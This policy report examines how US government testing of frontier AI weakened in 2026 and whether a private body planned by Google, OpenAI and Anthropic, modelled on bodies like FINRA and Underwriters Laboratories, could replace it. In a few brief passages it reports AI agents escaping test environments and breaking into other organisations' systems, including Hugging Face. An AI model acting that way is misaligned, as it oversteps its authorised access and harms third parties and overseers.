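# Private standards bodies as substitutes for government AI testing

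## What government AI testing does and how it weakened in the United States

In government AI testing, a public agency examines AI models, usually before release, to find out whether they could help someone cause serious harm or behave dangerously on their own. Governments began this testing in 2023 and focus mainly on frontier models, which are the most capable models at the time or close to it. No federal law in the United States requires companies to submit their models for testing, and those that do so act under voluntary agreements.

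The US government tests AI through a small unit of the Commerce Department that has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. This report calls it CAISI throughout. During 2026 it lost two directors, stopped publishing its reports and began answering informally to the White House. Over the same period, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic started planning a private standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and several states passed laws on private evaluators. How far such bodies could replace government testing depends on which parts of the work the government had been doing.

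### The basic terms

A standard is a written, agreed requirement or method against which a product, process or organisation can be checked. A standard for bicycle helmets, for example, sets how hard a blow a helmet must absorb. A technician who drops the helmet on an anvil and measures the shock is carrying out an evaluation. In AI, an evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A certification is an outside laboratory's statement that the helmet meets the standard, shown by a sticker on the helmet. Accreditation is a higher body's check that the laboratory is competent and impartial.

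The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body funded by American brokerage firms, is an example of a self-regulatory organisation. It writes rules for those firms and fines the ones that break them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

Certification requires a standard that a model can be judged against, but evaluation does not. A tester can measure how well a model writes attack code before anyone has agreed what level of skill is unacceptable, and a good deal of frontier AI testing has been done this way.

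### Six jobs for a government tester

Car safety is a fair example of a government doing the whole job. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration puts dummies in cars and crashes them into walls. Its researchers then analyse the data, share it with the public and prescribe national standards, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The agency can also order a recall. For AI models, the same work involves six tasks: setting danger thresholds, designing tests, running them, contributing classified knowledge, publishing results and compelling a fix.

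A danger threshold is the level of capability in something like hacking, decided in advance, at which a model needs special handling. CAISI has never had the authority to set one. Its remit covers guidelines, best practices and help with voluntary standards.

CAISI's main work has been designing and running tests. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often gave CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters because when a model refuses a dangerous request, testers learn little about what it could do if someone got around the refusal. The total is hard to judge, though, because it is NIST's own figure and was given without saying how many evaluations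 found a problem or led a company to change something.

The use of classified knowledge is the part of government testing that an outsider would find hardest to copy. Knowing where real weapons programmes and intruders get stuck helps testers judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen or a power grid is dangerous, and much of that knowledge is secret. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who give feedback and may join the evaluations.

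CAISI published some results until the summer of 2026, but its agreements with companies did not require it to. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

As for compelling a fix, CAISI could never do it. A company that disliked a finding could ignore it.

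The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, turned out to have more power than CAISI. On 12 June 2026, citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order's legal basis was export control. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) traces it to a 2018 statute on emerging technologies and to a rule that lets Commerce tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the authority plausible and the facts unclear. The federal government can therefore stop a frontier model, at least in some circumstances. But an export order controls who may use a model,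 so it is a clumsy way to get a flaw repaired, and it does not depend on any published test.

### CAISI from 2023 to 2026

The institute dates from the Biden administration, which issued an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023. Leading companies promised to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports. The first formal testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, came in August 2024, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. They gave the government access to major new models before and after release.

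Donald Trump rescinded the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived, but in June 2025 it got its second name, which dropped the word "safety", and a new remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the current form of that remit. The center was to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for back doors in the adversaries' systems. CAISI also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which makes it partly an advocate for the firms it tests.

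On paper, CAISI expanded over the next year. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five, not including Meta. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities.

Two directors left the center that spring and summer. The first lost the job in April, within days of getting it. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. The center still had no permanent director in early November.

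The public reports stopped at about the same time, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In late November the latest news item on the center's page was still an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. Testing may well have continued in private, but if so, the public has no way of knowing the results.

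CAISI has been short of money all along. It gets $10 million a year, which ABC News reported is about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, implying a British budget of about $80 million. Britain set up that counterpart in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American budget is smaller even though most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

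Critics worry most about the reporting line. In October the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around the time its first director of the year came and went. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

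Critics of the new arrangement fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the center standing and perhaps funds. All of the evidence for the arrangement comes from unnamed officials, none of whom has described a changed finding. But the halt to public reports makes the critics' fear much harder to dispel. While CAISI published, outside researchers could at least have compared a softened report with their own results.

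CAISI has no statute of its own, though bills in Congress would give it one. For now, an administration can rename it, redirect it or cut its resources without outside approval.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

Federal involvement in frontier AI grew during 2026, mostly in the security agencies and the White House.

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in front of executives on 21 May. He called off the event because he disliked the text, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. He signed a later version, Executive Order 14409, without ceremony on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

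Under the order, agencies build a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model it is developing has reached that level. If it has, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

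The United States now has an official responsible for setting a danger threshold. The threshold covers hacking but not biological or chemical weapons, both of which are in CAISI's remit. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer five and still comply with the framework. CAISI has no named role; the lead agencies consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, among others. In July, the Congressional Research Service listed further weaknesses: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It was also unclear who would pay, since the order relies on agencies' existing funds.

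In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu raises a different objection, that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding. Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners, since no public criteria exist. The second proposal looks easier to defend, because secrecy does more damage here than the director's double role. The car safety agency also writes the standard and tests against it, and few people object because its crash data are public.

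The White House kept more secret than the order required. The order classifies the benchmarking but does not require hiding the voluntary framework around it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met the 1 August deadline, then declined to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) did identify the subject, describing a set of tests for hacking ability that arrived weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems.

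By early September federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the framework, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy was publicly criticizing it, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). On 9 September advocates from the left and right told the president in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework "must be public". Their demand was reasonable on grounds of competition as well as safety. Large companies had read the document, but open-source developers mostly had not, Stan wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). On 10 September CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished.

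There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret. A developer who knows them can train a model to pass, and an attacker could learn from them what the government thinks is possible. These reasons do not justify secrecy about who takes part, how long a review lasts or what happens after a bad result.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

The second federal initiative leaves the testing to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which were not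 among CAISI's five developers in May, but not Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI.

The signatories had reason to want to show that they were acting on safety. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also reported incidents. In a September poll, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

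The accord has four steps, in a layout familiar from banking. Each company runs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into systems unprompted. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

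Unlike a financial auditor, who checks a company's books against rules that somebody else wrote, the accord's auditor checks whether controls the company designed are working. None of the four steps sends the auditor's findings beyond the board to CAISI, any other agency, or the public.

Enforcement is even vaguer. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) lists that remark among the open questions about enforcement. Trump also said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Six weeks later, the administration had still not explained how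 it would monitor the companies.

Outside experts disagreed about whether the accord was a sensible start, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw a balance between regulation and room to innovate. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wanted legal liability and regulation instead. The companies were already doing, or had previously promised, some of what they agreed to, so the accord's immediate effect may be small. Its best feature could be the signatories' acceptance that, in the future, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

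On 4 October, Trump announced something like an overseer, a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It is not clear whether this is the committee of ten he had in mind. By the middle of the month, the group had begun work and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

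In December, after a meeting with the task force, the six companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal monitoring teams, hire outside auditors and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

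Oddly, each company hires its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to use. That may be harmless, and an auditor hired early could even improve the standards. But each company will have its own standards, so the six companies could end up with six different sets. The dates give outsiders something to check in January, although the companies have committed to announcing only the roadmap.

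### Which jobs the government still does

| Job | CAISI's record | Rest of the federal government | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set danger thresholds | No authority to do so | NSA since June 2026, for hacking only, in secret | Never done by CAISI; now the NSA's job |
| Design tests | Yes | Classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409 | Still done |
| Run tests | Yes, more than 40 by May 2026 | Voluntary access of up to 30 days before release to partners | Still done as far as anyone outside can tell; no newer count |
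| Bring classified knowledge | Yes, with experts from other agencies | NSA leads on hacking | Still done |
| Publish results | Yes, until summer 2026 | Testing framework unpublished when CBS News checked in September | Lapsed |
| Compel a fix | No power to do so | Commerce cut off access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 under export law | Never done by CAISI |

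## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to set up a body that would test frontier models before release. SAFA grew out of that proposal. Hassabis wanted the federal government to oversee the body, but the three companies now plan to run SAFA without government oversight.

### Hassabis's proposal

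The body would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulator that works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that it write test protocols. It would also work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories to run tests in areas that bear on national security. The laboratories matter because they hold classified knowledge that a purely private tester would lack.

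The body would decide which models to test by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Any model scoring above a certain level would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether it was open or closed. Models below that level, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Executive Order 14409 had set the same maximum in June. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, attempts by a model to get around its safeguards, and signs of deception. The body would revise them perhaps every three months. Developers would help write the early versions, but Hassabis wanted the body eventually to build tests that developers had never seen, so that nobody could tune a model to pass them.

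Industry would provide most of the money. Hassabis's reason was that large-scale testing needs a lot of computing power and staff whom the AI companies would also want to hire.

In this voluntary stage, a company could submit a model, receive a bad result and release the model anyway. Once the protocol had proved "effective and robust", though, a frontier model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the United States. That would amount to a veto, which CAISI has never had. Creating one would presumably take a law or a federal rule, but Hassabis did not say which, or who would decide that the protocol was ready. He also did not say what result would count as a failure. The benchmarks determine which models need testing, but a model can be very capable without being too dangerous to release.

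Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading companies "if deemed necessary", again without saying who would decide.

Hassabis gave some details only in an interview, Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The board would also include representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The essay had asked only that it include independent experts and open-source representatives. Hassabis hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

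The proposal was popular with companies that rarely agree. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk praised it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". Fortune (2026) also named the heads of Block and Box as supporters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something stronger, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

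Recent experience helps explain the enthusiasm. After the Commerce Department's export order in June, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the return of its models with no established procedure, Axios reported. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, initially limited GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had vetted. A known review of at most 30 days would be better for a developer than that. The companies' support is therefore weak evidence of how strict they expected the tests to be.

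### How the government dropped out

For a few weeks the federal government seemed likely to adopt something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan in July, and Trump had not yet seen it. These details all came from anonymous sources. A White House official said only that the administration was considering several proposals.

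The plan would have let both the AI companies and Wall Street, which feared AI-assisted hacking, help set safety standards. It was unclear what tests the regulator would require, who would fund the regulator, or what the SEC would do.

The SEC looks like an awkward choice of supervisor. It knows the securities business, where it supervises FINRA, but has no comparable experience with pathogens or rogue software agents. If the private body knew far more than the SEC, the SEC's formal supervision might have little effect in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic were also still privately held, though both were considering going public.

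The companies made a similar offer abroad. At the G7 meeting of leading democracies, AI executives proposed a standards framework in which governments would share some oversight duties with companies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the leaders to agree, as long as government and civil society took part and the results were enforceable.

The White House considered a public-private body and drafted an executive order, which then stalled. 李, a reporter for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the most detailed freely available account. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations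 could be true, but they are not independent, because both articles retell the same report by The Information, which relied on unnamed people.

After the order stalled, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to 李. The companies had asked for a federal partner and failed to get one, so if this account is right, they did not choose self-regulation to avoid a government that was willing to regulate them.

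The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly urged AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis.

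The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported the name SAFA on 24 September, along with a plan to operate without government oversight and a launch date of late 2026 or early 2027. The project's existence is on the record, but its name, launch date, duties and candidates for its top jobs all rest on anonymous sources.

### SAFA's reported jobs

According to the reports, SAFA would have four jobs, one of which is to support third-party testing before a model's release. "Support" could mean paying for the tests, lending computing power or writing a common method. A common method would probably be the most useful, because it would let outsiders compare companies' results.

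SAFA would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. In one such incident, 李 notes, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, during a safety test. Useful rules would define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it and name who receives the report. Incident reporting may be the job that best suits a private body, because it needs little computing power and no secret intelligence, and each company can learn from the others' accidents. But the companies would have an interest in defining "incident" narrowly, and it is not clear whether the public would see the reports.

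Its third job would be to turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice, according to the Chinese report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026). If a company has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, for example, a standard could state which abilities, how hard the testers must try and how long before release they must start. An outsider could then tell whether the company had kept its word. The companies might, however, write down only what all three already do. The standards would also be voluntary, according to *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構*, a short item from Hong Kong's now財經.

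Finally, SAFA would decide what qualifications an independent auditor needs. This resembles accreditation, except that the accrediting body would belong to the companies being audited. The timing is also poor, because the companies will probably choose their first auditors before SAFA has decided who qualifies. Under the pledges that followed the September accord, they are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and SAFA might open around then at the earliest.

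None of the four jobs involves publishing test results, which CAISI has stopped doing. Hassabis's plan includes a compulsory pass, work with the National Laboratories and an independent majority on the board, none of which the reports mention.

### What the companies have not settled

The largest open question is whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does some testing, but some members of SAFA's working group think CAISI's resources are too small and want to add further tests, according to 李. They have not agreed how to divide the work. If SAFA only writes standards and CAISI stops testing, other private evaluators would have to take over.

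It is not yet clear which developers would take part in SAFA. It would set the benchmarks that define a frontier model, but the first round of evaluations is not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open-source models. Their models could come under the standards later by reaching the threshold, though without a law requiring participation, the developers could decline.

It is even less clear how SAFA would enforce its standards. Stan reported in late September that nobody had set out its powers. A voluntary body can usually publicise a breach, withhold its approval or expel the offender. Expulsion would be poorly suited to a group of three, because SAFA would lose a third of its members and the departing company would lose little unless customers, insurers or governments cared about membership.

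The candidates for SAFA's top posts reportedly include Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June 2026, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Some candidates had not been approached, although 金融界 reports that the companies had contacted Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Most qualified people in a field this small have such ties, but SAFA would still need rules on who must step aside when a friend's or employer's model comes up for review.

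Public news of SAFA seems to have stopped after September, and by early December there were no public reports of a launch, charter or chief executive. The White House accord, signed on 29 September, may have changed the plan, since it committed Meta and Nvidia as well as the three founders to meet and work on standards. SAFA could draft standards for that larger group, or the accord could make it unnecessary. The companies have not publicly said which.

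### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already share a safety organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which they announced with Microsoft on 26 July 2023. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*, called it possibly the industry's first real lobby, an early sign of suspicion about its purpose. The Forum is a nonprofit that also aims to advance frontier AI safety and industry standards, so it is not obvious why the three companies need a second body.

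李 describes SAFA as having more power to act and being able to take part directly in testing. This difference is only intended so far, because the working group has not decided whether SAFA will test anything. Microsoft is not among SAFA's reported founders, even though Nadella praised the original proposal.

The rivals have already cooperated through the Forum. In April 2026 they were using it to share information about Chinese competitors that copied their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which cited unnamed people. The competitors collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them. Stopping this protects every member's revenue, but cooperation would be harder when SAFA had to tell one member, in front of the other two, that a product worth billions was not ready.

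One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new body. This is one anonymous opinion, but it is hard to dismiss because the two organisations overlap.

### Arguments for private and public testing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) says that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether the leading developers' claims about safety and security are true, or whether their practices meet relevant standards. Consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains all face more rigorous checks. Any tester has to solve this problem, and the question is whether a private or a public body is more likely to do so.

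Supporters of a private body usually begin with pay and computing power, which are real constraints for CAISI. But these are reasons for a bigger budget, like the one Britain gives its institute, more than for private control. A fee on AI companies could fund a public tester just as it could fund SAFA, and companies can lend computing power to a government laboratory. The case for a private body is stronger on salaries, because civil-service pay rules can limit what an agency offers even when it has money.

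Another supposed advantage of a private body is speed, since it can rewrite a test without waiting for Congress. Quarterly revisions would suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. So far, though, the government has moved faster. CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations, while the body that Hassabis hoped to see working by the end of the year had not publicly opened by early December. Some of that delay came from waiting for the White House, so it is weak evidence about how SAFA would perform once open.

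The best argument for private testing may be that it spreads power. An administration can redirect CAISI at will, but evaluators outside the government would give the public a second opinion that no president could suppress. This requires several evaluators that do not all depend on the same companies. If there were only a single body, founded by three developers and also choosing the auditors, power would shift from the administration to those developers.

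One argument against private testing is that a body funded by its members has a reason not to anger them, since they can leave. It also cannot make a company hand over a model the company wants to withhold. Without a government partner, it would also struggle to get classified knowledge about weapons and intrusions, which Hassabis had planned to obtain through the National Laboratories. According to Stan, Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

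Some of these objections also apply to the government, since CAISI cannot compel companies either and has its own reasons to favour them. SAFA would not have to be very good to add something to the government testing that exists in December 2026. The government's clearest remaining advantages are its secret information and its ability to pass laws. This suggests that government testers should handle weapons and serious hacking, while private auditors check whether companies follow their own procedures. SAFA is not a good reason to let CAISI's testing lapse, since SAFA has not even committed to running tests.

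### The cartel charge

On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the competing Canadian AI company Cohere, attacked the project, accusing the big American developers of using fear to win control over everyone else's rules. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* calls the result "a cartel by any other name". Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, has also spoken of "cartel-like policy", according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

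Gomez mainly compares the planned body to credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the SEC officially recognized three firms as bond raters but did not publish how other firms could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still three. The companies whose bonds they rated paid them, and they later gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities.

The comparison with rating agencies fits SAFA's plan to qualify auditors better than SAFA as a whole. The barrier to entry for rating agencies came from a government designation, which SAFA does not have. If a law later required companies to use SAFA-approved auditors, the comparison would fit closely. Government backing would give SAFA the force it now lacks, but would also make exclusion from SAFA much more damaging. Published criteria and an open application process would remove much of that danger, and SAFA could adopt both before it opens.

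Gomez has a commercial interest, as do the companies being criticized. Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly answers the criticism, because smaller developers would not have to pay for tests. But Hassabis also told Axios that the frontier label would be a "prestige kind of asset". Banks, which are among Cohere's customers, might well prefer a supplier with the label, even for tasks where the extra capability made no difference.

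None of the three companies appears to have replied to Gomez directly. An earlier defence of such cooperation, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argues that joint safety work could prevent a race to the bottom. It also reports that the companies feared antitrust scrutiny and that Anthropic had asked regulators what they may do together. Gomez is therefore right that the developers want more room under competition law, although asking for guidance is milder than demanding an exemption.

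A more open process already exists. The American National Standards Institute's (ANSI) *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (June 2026) invited industry, government, academia and civil society to work on a framework for frontier AI risks. ANSI accredits the committee doing the work. Cohere could join that committee without its rivals' permission. This process may well be slower than an agreement among three companies, but SAFA could adopt its results and limit its own work to details that only frontier developers need.

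The word "cartel" applies most directly to a coordinated slowdown, since competitors who agree to hold back a product are doing what cartels do, whatever their motive. Hassabis's essay includes that possibility, and Amodei called for slower development the day before Gomez wrote. SAFA's reported jobs do not include coordinating a slowdown.

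## Product certification by Underwriters Laboratories

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is an American organisation that has tested products for safety since 1894. It began with electrical equipment, then a new and poorly understood fire risk, and its mark now appears on goods from space heaters to sprinkler fittings. UL is private and cannot ban products, but a manufacturer would struggle to sell many electrical products in the United States without a mark from UL or one of its rivals. The source of UL's influence matters for SAFA, which would also be private and, as far as anyone has reported, have no legal powers.

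### From sample to mark

UL has a written standard for electric space heaters, for example, which covers such things as how hot the casing may get and what happens if someone knocks the heater over. The manufacturer sends in a sample, and UL's engineers test it against the standard. If it passes, UL writes a description of the approved design, including its components, and the factory must build every heater that carries the UL mark to match. UL Solutions, the part of UL that does the testing, describes these steps in *FUStart* (2023), a guide for manufacturers.

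When a factory is new to UL, an inspector usually checks its first production run before it can ship heaters with the UL mark. After that, inspectors visit unannounced, normally at least four times a year for electrical appliances. The inspection rules of UL Solutions (2023) require the factory to let them in immediately during working hours. The inspectors pick heaters at random, compare them with the approved design, review the factory's test records and sometimes watch its staff run tests. They may also send heaters to a UL laboratory, and UL occasionally takes samples from the open market.

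If a heater does not match the description, the manufacturer has to correct it, remove the mark or scrap it. UL can insist on this because it controls the mark. Under the service terms of UL Solutions (2024), using the mark commits a manufacturer to the inspections and fees. UL's heaviest penalty is to withdraw permission to use the mark. New heaters can then no longer carry it, but those already sold stay in people's homes, and UL cannot order a recall.

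### Why manufacturers submit

The early pressure for certification came from fire insurers, who lost money when bad wiring burned down a building. UL's founder, William Henry Merrill, was a young electrical engineer who had worked as an inspector for Boston's insurers. He opened a laboratory in Chicago with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report in March 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. UL published its first list of approved devices in 1898, and by 1901 a national association of fire insurers was sponsoring it. The insurers knew from their claims which hazards cost them money. They could also charge more for a building full of unapproved equipment, or refuse to cover it.

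Local governments added to the pressure. Many states and towns have adopted the National Electrical Code, a model set of wiring rules published by a private fire-safety association. *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (Aronstein, 2024) reports that the inspectors who enforced the code relied on UL's label and at one time would not pass an installation without it. Electricians therefore had little reason to buy unlabelled equipment. Some rules name UL directly. New Jersey requires UL-listed space heaters in hotels and UL-listed smoke alarms in certain homes.

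Retailers often want a certification mark too, because they can be sued if a product causes a fire. Counterfeiters fake the mark, evidently because they think it helps sales. In December 2025, UL Solutions warned of carbon monoxide alarms sold on Amazon that carried its mark even though it had never tested them.

### Federal recognition of private laboratories

Federal workplace rules once favored UL. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required third-party testing of certain equipment, and 23 provisions named or implied UL and Factory Mutual Research Corporation as the only acceptable laboratories. Rivals complained that they were losing business as a result, and one in Baltimore sued. In 1988 OSHA removed both names and opened the work to any "nationally recognized testing laboratory" (Federal Register, 1988).

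To be recognized, a laboratory must show OSHA that it can test the equipment, check that products continue to conform, and handle complaints. It must also be independent of the manufacturers and sellers. The public can examine each application. One contractors' association objected that the existing private system worked well and that unfamiliar labels would confuse people, but OSHA found no evidence of a safety problem or likely confusion.

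OSHA recognised the first laboratory in 1989, and by 2020 there were 19, according to *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020) by Intertek, a competitor of UL. OSHA can also withdraw recognition, as it did with Applied Research Laboratories in 2008, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

The government uses published criteria to decide which laboratories are fit to test the heaters, and leaves the testing to them. This is probably the part of the system most worth copying for AI. A similar programme would answer much of Aidan Gomez's objection to letting SAFA qualify auditors. But manufacturers can shop around for a lenient laboratory, so the agency needs enough expertise to notice when one lowers its standards.

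### The Federal Pacific circuit breakers

UL's system failed badly with Stab-Lok circuit breakers, made by the Federal Pacific Electric Company. A breaker cuts the current when a circuit carries too much, before the wires get hot enough to start a fire. UL's standard requires it to trip within a set time at 135% of its rated current, and faster at 200%.

Federal Pacific's own staff tested its circuit breakers at the company's facilities while a UL inspector watched, and UL did no independent testing. Aronstein writes that the company cheated for years and put UL labels on breakers that did not reliably meet the standard. Electricians installed them in millions of homes. UL said it had not known about the fraud.

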